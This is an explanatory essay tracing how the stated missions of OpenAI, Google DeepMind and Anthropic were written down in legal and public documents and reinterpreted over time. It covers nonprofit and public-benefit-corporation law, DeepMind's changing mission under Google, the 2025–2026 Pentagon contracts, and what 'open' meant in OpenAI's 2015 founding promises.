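# How AI labs' stated missions were publicly interpreted and reinterpreted over time

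## What counts as an AI lab's mission, and where is it written down?

AI labs are the companies and nonprofits that develop advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the large ones publish a mission statement, a short account of what the lab exists to do. DeepMind's founders, who started the company in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, wanted to "solve intelligence". OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later released ChatGPT, has the mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, commits itself to developing AI responsibly. Recruits, reporters, regulators and judges have interpreted these missions differently, and the labs have changed both the wording and how they interpret it.

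OpenAI's mission sentence leaves much undecided, including what is to be built. The OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sam Altman, the chief executive, later repeated the mission in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* but defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet only one of these definitions. OpenAI also doesn't have to build AGI itself, because under the Charter it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

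"Benefits" is no clearer, because free access to a chatbot, a cure for a disease and a share of the profits would all qualify, and a lab would organise itself differently to deliver each. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), a group of advisers that OpenAI convened, reported enthusiasm for the mission among the community organisations it consulted, but also a worry that "all" too often "ends up meaning 'some'".

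The mission also leaves open how to pursue it and who judges success. When it set up its first for-profit company, OpenAI (2019) wrote that for the time being it would work only on new AI technologies and "not commercial products". Less than four years later, it released ChatGPT under the same mission. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a fiduciary duty being a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. But it named nobody in the Charter who could sue on humanity's behalf. Finding out who can requires looking at the other places where labs write down their missions.

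### Certificates of incorporation and the organisations they create

The certificate of incorporation has the most legal force, because it creates the organisation and fixes its purpose. OpenAI's first certificate, from December 2015, is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a packet that the lab's lawyers sent to California's charity registry. Under the certificate's purpose clause, the corporation would provide "funding for research, development and distribution of technology" related to AI, and would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The clause doesn't mention AGI or humanity. On the registration form in the same packet, OpenAI gave a different goal, to advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way would probably do humanity the most good.

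An organisation's legal form determines who can change its certificate and who can go to court over it. A nonprofit has no owners and cannot distribute profits, though it can earn money and pay salaries. Under OpenAI's original bylaws, the directors were the corporation's only members. Members voted on amendments to the certificate, so the board could rewrite the purpose without outside consent.

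Freeing the assets from the old purpose would have been harder. The certificate "irrevocably" dedicated OpenAI's property to the purposes stated in it, and assets given for a charitable purpose carry a legal duty, called a charitable trust, to use them only for that purpose. State attorneys general enforce this duty on behalf of the public, which generally cannot sue for itself. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings spoke in Delaware News (2025) of an "ongoing duty" to hold OpenAI accountable.

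A nonprofit also cannot sell shares, and by 2019 OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It created OpenAI LP, a partnership under the nonprofit's control that it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a fixed multiple, and everything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The multiple for the first investors was 100, so TechCrunch calculated that someone who put in $10 million would reach the cap only at $1 billion. A cap that high would matter only if the company succeeded on an enormous scale, but OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its backers.

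No statute defines a capped-profit company, so OpenAI set out its priorities in private contracts. Investors and employees signed papers, headed by a large purple box, accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only board members without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained that OpenAI abandoned this arrangement, including the profit cap, in October 2025.

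The replacement was a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic also uses this form. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". That is somewhat stronger than the statute, under which the board must balance the mission against the other interests and decides how much weight to give it.

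Enforcing even the balance is difficult. PBC directors owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to help, so a member of "humanity" has no claim. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's 2026 valuation at $852 billion, which would make a 2% stake worth about $17 billion. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold falls to 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so a listing would let far more stockholders sue over the mission. But Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, warned in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that a listing would increase the pressure to make money.

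They would probably lose, because a director who makes an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook applied this safe harbour to MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. MPower needed cash urgently, and two of its lenders offered a deal that would raise their holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Stockholders with more than half the shares asked for a vote and did not get one. Investors holding nearly 30% then sued, and Cook dismissed the case before trial.

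*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the board of a public benefit corporation should have significant protection if it acts on good information, without conflicts and with a rational purpose. However, I would not read the case as a test of missions.

The plaintiffs complained about price and dilution, and nobody argued that the directors had neglected the students. Cook also held that PBC directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, have no duty to get stockholders the best price when they sell control of the company. The PBC form therefore protects directors who don't put the mission ahead of profit almost as well as it protects those who do.

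A public benefit corporation can also become a conventional corporation fairly easily. In 2020, Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority of stockholders to approve the conversion, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn.

OpenAI's PBC is under tighter control than most because a nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives both the same mission. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend the article containing that mission, and the nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting. The PBC must report publicly on its progress every year, while the statute requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

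Ebrahim objects that the mission never mentions safety, which makes it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. The objection is persuasive even though a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release, because anyone challenging the committee's judgment would have to measure it against a mission statement about benefit.

Anthropic's outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. Anthropic has no parent charity.

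### Tax returns, prospectuses and published promises

US nonprofits describe their mission every year on Form 990, a public tax return. The organisation's officers write the description and can reword it each year without amending the certificate of incorporation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can penalise a false return, but the mission line does not replace the legal purpose. It is mostly useful as a dated record of how a nonprofit chose to describe itself. Other IRS filings can be just as revealing. OpenAI told the agency in 2016 that sharing its research was "central to the mission", according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

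A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a prospectus, which it drafts with its lawyers and can amend until the sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The cover also includes the standard warnings that the information may change and that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not vouched for its accuracy.

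Investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, so a lab has strong reasons not to exaggerate there. But such a suit is about whether the company misled its investors, so a company that frankly disclosed it might neglect its mission would have little to fear from one.

Published principles such as the OpenAI Charter are binding only to the extent that other documents make them so. The company writes them and can normally revise them as it likes. From 2019, the capped-profit contracts bound investors and staff to the Charter. Since 2025, the California agreement has required the public benefit corporation (PBC) to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission.

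This matters because the Charter contains OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original restructuring plan, welcomed the Charter's return but noted that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were written into the certificate, which OpenAI had not done.

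Launch announcements are weaker still, because a company's leaders and press staff write them, nobody has to approve a change, and outsiders can usually only cite them when arguing about what the company promised. They are also loosely worded. In its 2019 post, OpenAI first gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and a few paragraphs later as "ensuring the creation and adoption of safe and beneficial AGI". The second wording makes building AGI part of the goal, whereas under the Charter it was one route among others.

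An executive's essay, like Altman's, comes last because one person can write and replace it, and no one can enforce it. Still, reporters and recruits may well read it more closely than any certificate of incorporation.

### Restatement and reinterpretation

One way a mission can change is through restatement, a change in its wording. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Simon Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's tax returns year by year and found that OpenAI had shortened its mission statement to a single sentence in the return for 2024. In a second note, Willison (2026) recorded a smaller change at Anthropic, whose stated purpose went from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" to humanity's "long term benefit".

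A reinterpretation gives new meaning to words that stay the same, and it is harder to detect because no single document records it. Altman's definition of AGI is one example. Another is how OpenAI relates its mission to profit, which changed while the mission sentence stayed nearly identical. In 2019 OpenAI put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors", but its account of the 2025 structure has "mission and commercial success advance together".

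People can also reinterpret the same mission in opposite ways at the same time. In a letter to California's Attorney General, OpenAI (2025) described its history as "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". Not For Private Gain judged the completed restructuring "inherently contrary" to that mission, but conceded that the restructuring was much better than the first proposal.

### What vague missions might do

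Eric Eisenberg, a communication scholar, made the classic case for vague organisational goals in 1984, under the name strategic ambiguity. People in organisations have several goals, often conflicting ones, and he rejected clarity as a standard for judging how they communicate. He argued that vagueness makes change easier and promotes "unified diversity", in which people share a phrase but keep their own interpretations of it. He said it also amplifies what listeners already think of the speaker and "preserves privileged positions".

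Others see vagueness mainly as an obstacle. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe research on joint projects in which people start with unstated and differing aims and then cannot agree on what to do. Annette Markham's 1996 study of a small design company, summarised in the Institute for PR's *Ambiguous Communication*, suggests that employees may lack the power to use the freedom that vague instructions seem to give them.

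The most common complaint about AI labs concerns accountability. The Tech Policy Press commentary *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged the company to define "safe" and "benefit all of humanity" in the certificate of its public benefit corporation, so that the commitments would be public and durable.

Both sides may be right about different documents. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), a case study of a cooperative, reports that vague job descriptions left key positions dysfunctional and brought on a crisis, but that vague bylaws let members reinterpret their goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent.

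Both theories can be applied to AI labs, though neither is about AI. If Eisenberg is right, a vague mission should help a lab recruit people who disagree, such as a researcher who fears AGI and one who mainly wants to build it. His critics would expect some of those recruits to leave once a decision forces the lab to choose one reading. On Eisenberg's account, a dispute over control should favour whoever already has the authority to interpret the mission. On the accountability view, such disputes should be hard to settle because each side can quote the same sentence.

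Vague mission statements could affect public trust in two ways, which surveys could in principle tell apart. If vague words amplify existing opinions, people who already like a lab should read its mission generously, people who distrust it should read the mission as cover, and opinion should split. If vagueness mainly weakens accountability, trust should fall more generally as people find that they cannot hold the lab to its promises.

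## What became of DeepMind's mission inside Google?

Demis Hassabis first showed the name DeepMind in public in August 2010, on a slide at a conference near San Francisco. He had been a chess prodigy, run a video game studio and earned a doctorate in neuroscience. His talk was about how to build AGI, but according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for the Economist's magazine 1843, he most needed a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

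Hassabis later recalled his pitch for the company that year: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." People were "quite confused", he said in a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026).

The dated texts start in January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind. The startup's website then described it as "a cutting edge artificial intelligence company", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m*. An archived copy of the site from 13 October 2014 has "Solve Intelligence" under the heading "Our Mission". The second half of the slogan was in print by 2015, when IBTimes UK reported a speech in which Hassabis described the mission as to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". Hodson wrote that the mission statement had stayed the same since the founding in November 2010. That may be right,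 but he was writing nine years after the founding, when the slogan was already well known.

### How the press read the mission

Trade reporters covering DeepMind's sale to Google wanted to know which Google product it would be used for. Mobile Marketing Magazine noted that the company's first commercial work had been in simulations, e-commerce and games, and asked whether Google wanted it for search. It also reported that Facebook had been in serious talks to buy DeepMind. Other people in the industry took DeepMind's larger ambition seriously, and worry about Google's lead in AI was one of the motives for founding OpenAI.

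In the 2015 speech, Hassabis said DeepMind's mission aligned with Google's mission to organise the world's information, because AGI was "a process that automatically converts unstructured information into actionable knowledge". Under this reinterpretation, "everything else" could include Google's products, and IBTimes UK listed better YouTube recommendations among the likely uses.

AlphaGo revived the grander interpretation of DeepMind's mission. In March 2016 the program beat a world champion at Go, a board game that people had thought too intuitive for computers, about a decade earlier than experts had predicted. Some 280 million people watched the match. Hodson called it a PR coup and wrote that AlphaGo's style seemed to put DeepMind ahead in the quest for a program that could treat disease and manage cities. Hassabis encouraged such hopes, telling the Observer newspaper that he expected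 AGI to master subjects including cancer, climate change and macroeconomics.

By 2019, though, Hodson was also hearing doubts. DeepMind's program for the video game Breakout would fail if someone moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen, and current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told him they doubted that training in simulated worlds would lead to AGI. These doubts were at least about whether DeepMind could achieve its stated mission to "solve intelligence."

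### What Google promised in 2014

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating how DeepMind would fit inside Google. Hodson reported that DeepMind would operate as a separate entity with access to Google's cash and computing power. The Information reported at the time of the sale that Google would set up an ethics board to make sure it didn't abuse the technology. According to Hassabis, the acquisition agreement ruled out using any of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026, quotes those words in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

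Journalists could confirm little about the ethics board. Five years after the sale, a source familiar with the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement told Hodson about the contract, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. A second source said all three founders sat on the board, but its membership was still secret. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement but said that ethical oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

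The evidence for the strongest promise comes from anonymous sources. Even if they were right, the board's power covered only AGI, which did not yet exist, and someone would first have had to decide that a system qualified. Until then, the agreement as Hodson described it would have done little to stop Google from taking over the rest of DeepMind's work.

In 2016 DeepMind set up a health division under co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Suleyman promised that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and he appointed an outside panel to review the work. In November 2018, news came that Google's new health division would absorb the team, and partner hospitals got three days' notice.

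DeepMind told Hodson that none of the contracts had moved to Google yet, that none would without the hospitals' consent, and that making Streams a Google service did not allow Google to use the data in other products. This is a reasonable answer about privacy, but it doesn't address who was in charge. The outside panel had not settled that either. According to people familiar with his departure, one member, Mike Bracken, quit in 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. Its chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed and said that members' freedom to speak openly had produced "more radical governance" than Bracken expected.

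### The independence talks

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders had considered, among other ideas, a legal form used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had called off the talks. The same report described a new plan for ethical review by a board made up mostly of senior Google executives.

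Google had good commercial reasons to refuse. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and Google executives kept saying that Google's future lay in AI. According to Hodson, DeepMind's bargaining power came from good publicity and its staff's loyalty to Hassabis. That made it risky for Google to upset him, but he still could not overrule DeepMind's only shareholder. And unlike OpenAI, DeepMind had never been a charity, so no attorney general could step in to protect its mission.

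Hassabis has since described this as a change of approach. He told his biographer that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning through rules that would hold even if the two sides stopped trusting each other. He then decided to build trust with Google instead and to have a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up. Turner, who quotes these remarks, thinks very little has come of that seat.

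### From "solve intelligence" to "build AI responsibly"

The mission's wording also softened inside Google, although the intermediate versions are hard to date. A company profile on the careers site Escape the City, written after the sale, gives the mission as "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place." Another DeepMind text, which survives as a repost in Lifeboat Foundation's *Welcome to DeepMind*, has "solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity". Both keep the research goal but replace "everything else" with a more modest and more obviously benevolent aim.

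The research goal was missing from the April 2023 announcement that Google was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI research group. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that the merger would speed up progress towards a world in which AI "helps solve the biggest challenges facing humanity". He still mentioned AGI, but he also looked forward to delivering "AI research and products" with Google's product teams, and a vice president of product joined his leadership group. ChatGPT had been released less than five months earlier, and reporters treated the merger as a competitive move. In *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, Alba and Love (2023) wrote that Google was trying "to keep from falling behind", under a headline that began "Playing catch up in A.I."

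The new sentence appeared some time later. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, used nearly the present wording in an undated Google Cloud article that calls Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, its most capable model "to date". Google announced Gemini in December 2023, so the article is probably from the following months. By September 2025, when an archive stored a copy of Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI*, the official version was "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The wording on the lab's About page has become even closer to OpenAI's mission, promising to "ensure AI benefits everyone".

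Hassabis has kept using the old mission statement in interviews, including the one at Stanford. It may still describe what he wants, but the lab no longer promises it.

The lab lost a research goal that it could fail at. Nobody had defined what it would mean to "solve intelligence", but in 2019 an outsider could still say that DeepMind hadn't done it and might never do it. It is much harder to fail to "build AI responsibly", because a lab can say it has fulfilled that mission each time it releases a useful product after some careful testing.

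DeepMind's old mission statement, however, set no limits. The company could have solved intelligence recklessly, or for an army, and still fulfilled its mission. "Responsibly" adds a duty of care, and "benefit humanity" specifies whom the work is for. Critics can quote both phrases back at the company, and its own employees soon did. But Google decides what counts as responsible, and in 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

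### Google's AI Principles and the 2025 revision

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. The company promised not to "design or deploy AI" in weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That year, DeepMind and Hassabis signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. DeepMind's *Safety and Ethics* web page cited the pledge as an example of "ruling out the use of AI technology in certain fields".

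On 4 February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis announced the change in a post with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They argued that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. In place of the bans, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

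Asked about it later, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied that this could not be true, as Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Hassabis may have meant that Google still cared about the same dangers and would now judge them case by case. But Turner is right that the text changed. An employee could have cited the 2018 list to say that Google had ruled out a proposed contract, whereas the new principles leave that judgment to management.

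The Pentagon had been pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk". Google agreed in April 2026, signing a contract that allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the Pentagon may not use the AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance unless humans oversee it, but Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful uses. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its own. If those reports are accurate, Google has little power to enforce the stated limit on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

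Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended military work in a memo to staff without confirming that the contract existed. "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days", he wrote, according to Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. He added that Google shared the view that today's AI is unsuitable for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without human oversight. Google could also point out that its competitors had signed similar terms. Fortune (2026) noted that Google did not have this argument during the Maven protests.

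Employees had tried to prevent the deal. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a petition with about 250 signatures and a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, which Turner sent to Hassabis. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner. After the signing, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, used the mission's own words in her October resignation letter, writing that there might be a "fantasy world" in which AI could "benefit humanity", but that "it's not this world" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

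Others turned to labour law. In May 2026, UK staff asked Google to recognise two unions, and their demands included restoring the abandoned commitment on weapons and surveillance. Google declined but offered talks, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The talks went badly. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on such disputes in the UK, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot of about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind said it had "acted in good faith from the outset".

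By 1 December, organisers were preparing for a vote. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), they said they wanted a collective agreement that would let staff refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. Such an agreement might do more than restoring the old principles, because Google could not change it just by publishing a blog post.

### Did Google absorb the mission or pay for it?

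Most of this history fits the view that a product company absorbed DeepMind's mission. Google took over DeepMind's health team, refused to give the lab independence, merged it with a group that served Google's products, and dropped the limits on military use.

The best evidence on the other side is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Biologists need these shapes to understand diseases and design drugs. An early version beat its competitors in 2018, and a much better one followed in 2020. Hassabis gave AlphaFold away, and in 2024 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. At least in biology, AlphaFold is close to what he had promised investors.

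DeepMind would have struggled to pay for such research alone. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million, and most of its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. Hassabis had considered funding the research by making games, but his previous games company had closed in 2005 after several flops. According to Fortune, he has said that the sale to Google set the stage for AlphaFold, and DeepMind's financial accounts support that claim.

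AlphaFold is weaker evidence of how Google behaved later, because DeepMind built it before the independence talks collapsed and before the merger, when by Hodson's account Google had not interfered much. It is therefore evidence for the benefits of a rich owner who leaves researchers alone. DeepMind also predicted protein structures with a specialised system, without solving intelligence first. Hassabis now says that the "broad arcs" of the 2010 plan have gone "unbelievably well". In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Manyika likewise describes solving scientific problems as Hassabis's goal all along. That is a narrower reading of "everything else" than the one Hassabis gave the Observer, and it leaves out YouTube and the Pentagon.

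Google's money made part of DeepMind's mission achievable, and as the owner, Google decided who else could use the results. Hassabis probably could not have had the money without giving up that control. Facebook, the other serious bidder, offered more money, but nothing suggests that it would have given him more control.

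## What did "open" mean in OpenAI's founding promise?

OpenAI's founders repeatedly worried about Google's lead in AI in the emails they wrote while planning their lab. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit structure under which the technology "belongs to the world". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this exchange and other messages made public through OpenAI's own posts and a lawsuit between the two men.

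Altman did not plan to publish everything. In June he told Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Open-sourcing code means releasing it for anyone to use and modify. Under his plan, a foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to apply it when the answer wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

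On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, Altman emailed Musk to propose a firmer rule. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to the requirement. OpenAI (2024) published the email with Musk's reply, which dealt only with the corporate structure. The bylaws that took effect in January 2016 don't contain the rule.

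### What OpenAI promised in writing

OpenAI's founding announcement, published on 11 December 2015, uses the word "open" only in the lab's name. OpenAI (2015) wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", which could mean code, a paper or a blog post, and that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". This wording didn't require researchers to publish, and they could follow it by writing a blog post without releasing the code. The promise to share patents was firmer, but OpenAI might never have had any.

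The founders had considered a stronger commitment. In drafts from 8 December, Musk and Altman each described disseminating AI technology "as broadly as possible" as part of OpenAI's own work. The final announcement expressed only a belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and did not specify who would distribute it.

Even that sentence survives in two versions. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published on launch day by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, reproduced the announcement with the statement that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". AFP's news story *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) has the same words, but the version now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely". The New York Times also quoted the sentence without "safely" in its launch story, so both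 versions were probably circulating in December 2015, and OpenAI may not have removed the word later.

In its certificate of incorporation, signed three days before the launch, OpenAI had promised only to "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable", without explaining when that would be. The same clause says unconditionally that the technology "will benefit the public", so the certificate already treated the benefits as owed to everyone, even if OpenAI didn't share the technology itself.

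OpenAI made its strongest written promise of openness in its 2016 application for tax exemption, where it told the IRS that it would "share software it has developed with the world under open source software licenses", as the Associated Press reported. It also said it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis". The passages the AP quoted contain no exception for dangerous work. A year later, on its California registration form, OpenAI wrote more loosely that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way".

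### How the press reported the launch

Musk cared a great deal about the announcement's opening paragraphs, which he expected to be "what the press mostly quotes". He also told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, had wanted the text to appeal to researchers, but Musk preferred to write for the general public because he saw value in "having the public root for us to succeed".

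Most reporters led with the money and the famous backers. Markoff's *Artificial-Intelligence Research Center Is Founded by Silicon Valley Investors*, in The New York Times, began with the investors and their plan to benefit humanity, followed by the $1 billion. Markoff mentioned an "open-source theme" only near the end. The BBC's *Tech giants pledge $1bn for 'altruistic AI' venture, OpenAI* included both the pledge and the venture's nonprofit status in its first sentence.

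In Fortune, Higginbotham (2015) also started with the $1 billion, but immediately added that "any advances will be made publicly available", which turned OpenAI's encouragement to publish into a guarantee. The Next Web reported more carefully that researchers would be "encouraged" to share their work.

In *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015), an interview published on Medium, Steven Levy first introduced OpenAI as a new rival to Google, Apple, Facebook and others that were already competing for researchers. He then wrote that, unlike them, it was a nonprofit that "vows to make its results public and its patents royalty-free". OpenAI's announcement never mentions Google, but Altman did in the interview, saying that OpenAI was not a for-profit company "like a Google" and so did not have to enrich shareholders.

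Altman then went much further than the announcement. He told Levy he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone", and added that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". When Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", Musk said the founders had debated the question "quite a bit", and Altman answered that many AIs, used by many people, would hold back the occasional bad actor.

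Fortune (2015) pointed out within days that the "pledge of openness" was partly a recruiting tool. It also noted that Facebook published its research quickly and that Google published too, though often only after gaining an advantage from the work. Sharing papers and code was therefore not unusual for a lab in 2015, but Altman's promise was remarkable because it covered superhuman AI.

In March 2016, a Wired fact checker asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away "ALL of its research". Brockman drafted an answer and sent it to Musk for approval. He wrote that OpenAI thought it best to give its research away in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He said OpenAI would always give away "all the benefits of all of our research". Musk replied that this sounded good. In April, Wired published *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan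 to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, which told readers that OpenAI would eventually share most or all of its research and that the founders aimed to "give away what may become the 21st century's most transformative technology".

### The $1 billion

The $1 billion funding commitment was the most widely reported part of the launch and the least solid. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but on 22 November Musk told Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing $1 billion and wrote, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

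In the announcement, OpenAI said its funders "have committed $1 billion", but it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. Musk told Markoff that every listed contributor had made "a substantial commitment", but the founders would not tell him how much each contributor had given. Some outlets treated the pledge as money already in hand. The Next Web, for example, wrote of "nearly $1 billion in funding".

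More than eight years later, OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, for a total of roughly $135 million, or about a seventh of the announced sum. OpenAI published these figures while Musk was suing it and blamed him for part of the shortfall, writing that he withheld funding in late 2017 during a dispute over control.

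The funders may well have meant the pledge in 2015. But readers would have assumed that the named donors had together promised $1 billion, when the figure seems to have depended largely on one man's private offer to make up the difference. The shortfall also bears on openness, because OpenAI later gave its need for money as a reason to sell access to its models. Still, full payment would not have met that need for long. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need "billions of dollars per year".

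### Hassabis's objection and Sutskever's reply

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI launched, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Musk to say he had seen him, Altman and others "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" in interviews. Hassabis presumed Musk realised that open sourcing was no "panacea" for the safety problem. He wrote that there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and could increase the risk to the world. He linked to a blog post that set out some of them and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. OpenAI blacked out Hassabis's name when it released the correspondence, but a trial exhibit republished in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him.

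In the 2015 post *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a race between a careful developer, who tests an AI until sure that it is safe, and a careless one, who doesn't. The careless developer has the advantage because testing takes time. If the careful one publishes everything, the careless one can also copy the work and run it before the tests are finished. Openness would therefore let "the most careless person in the world" decide how soon the AI is run.

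Alexander accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and remained easy to control, because then the main danger would be one company having too much power. He worried about a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from modest to superhuman ability that would leave no time for other people's AIs to restore the balance. He hoped OpenAI's leaders at least had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

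Musk forwarded Hassabis's email to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Sutskever replied within the hour. He fairly summarised the argument that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes things easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He did not dispute it, and wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open".

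He then wrote that the "Open in openAI means that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI" once it was built, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

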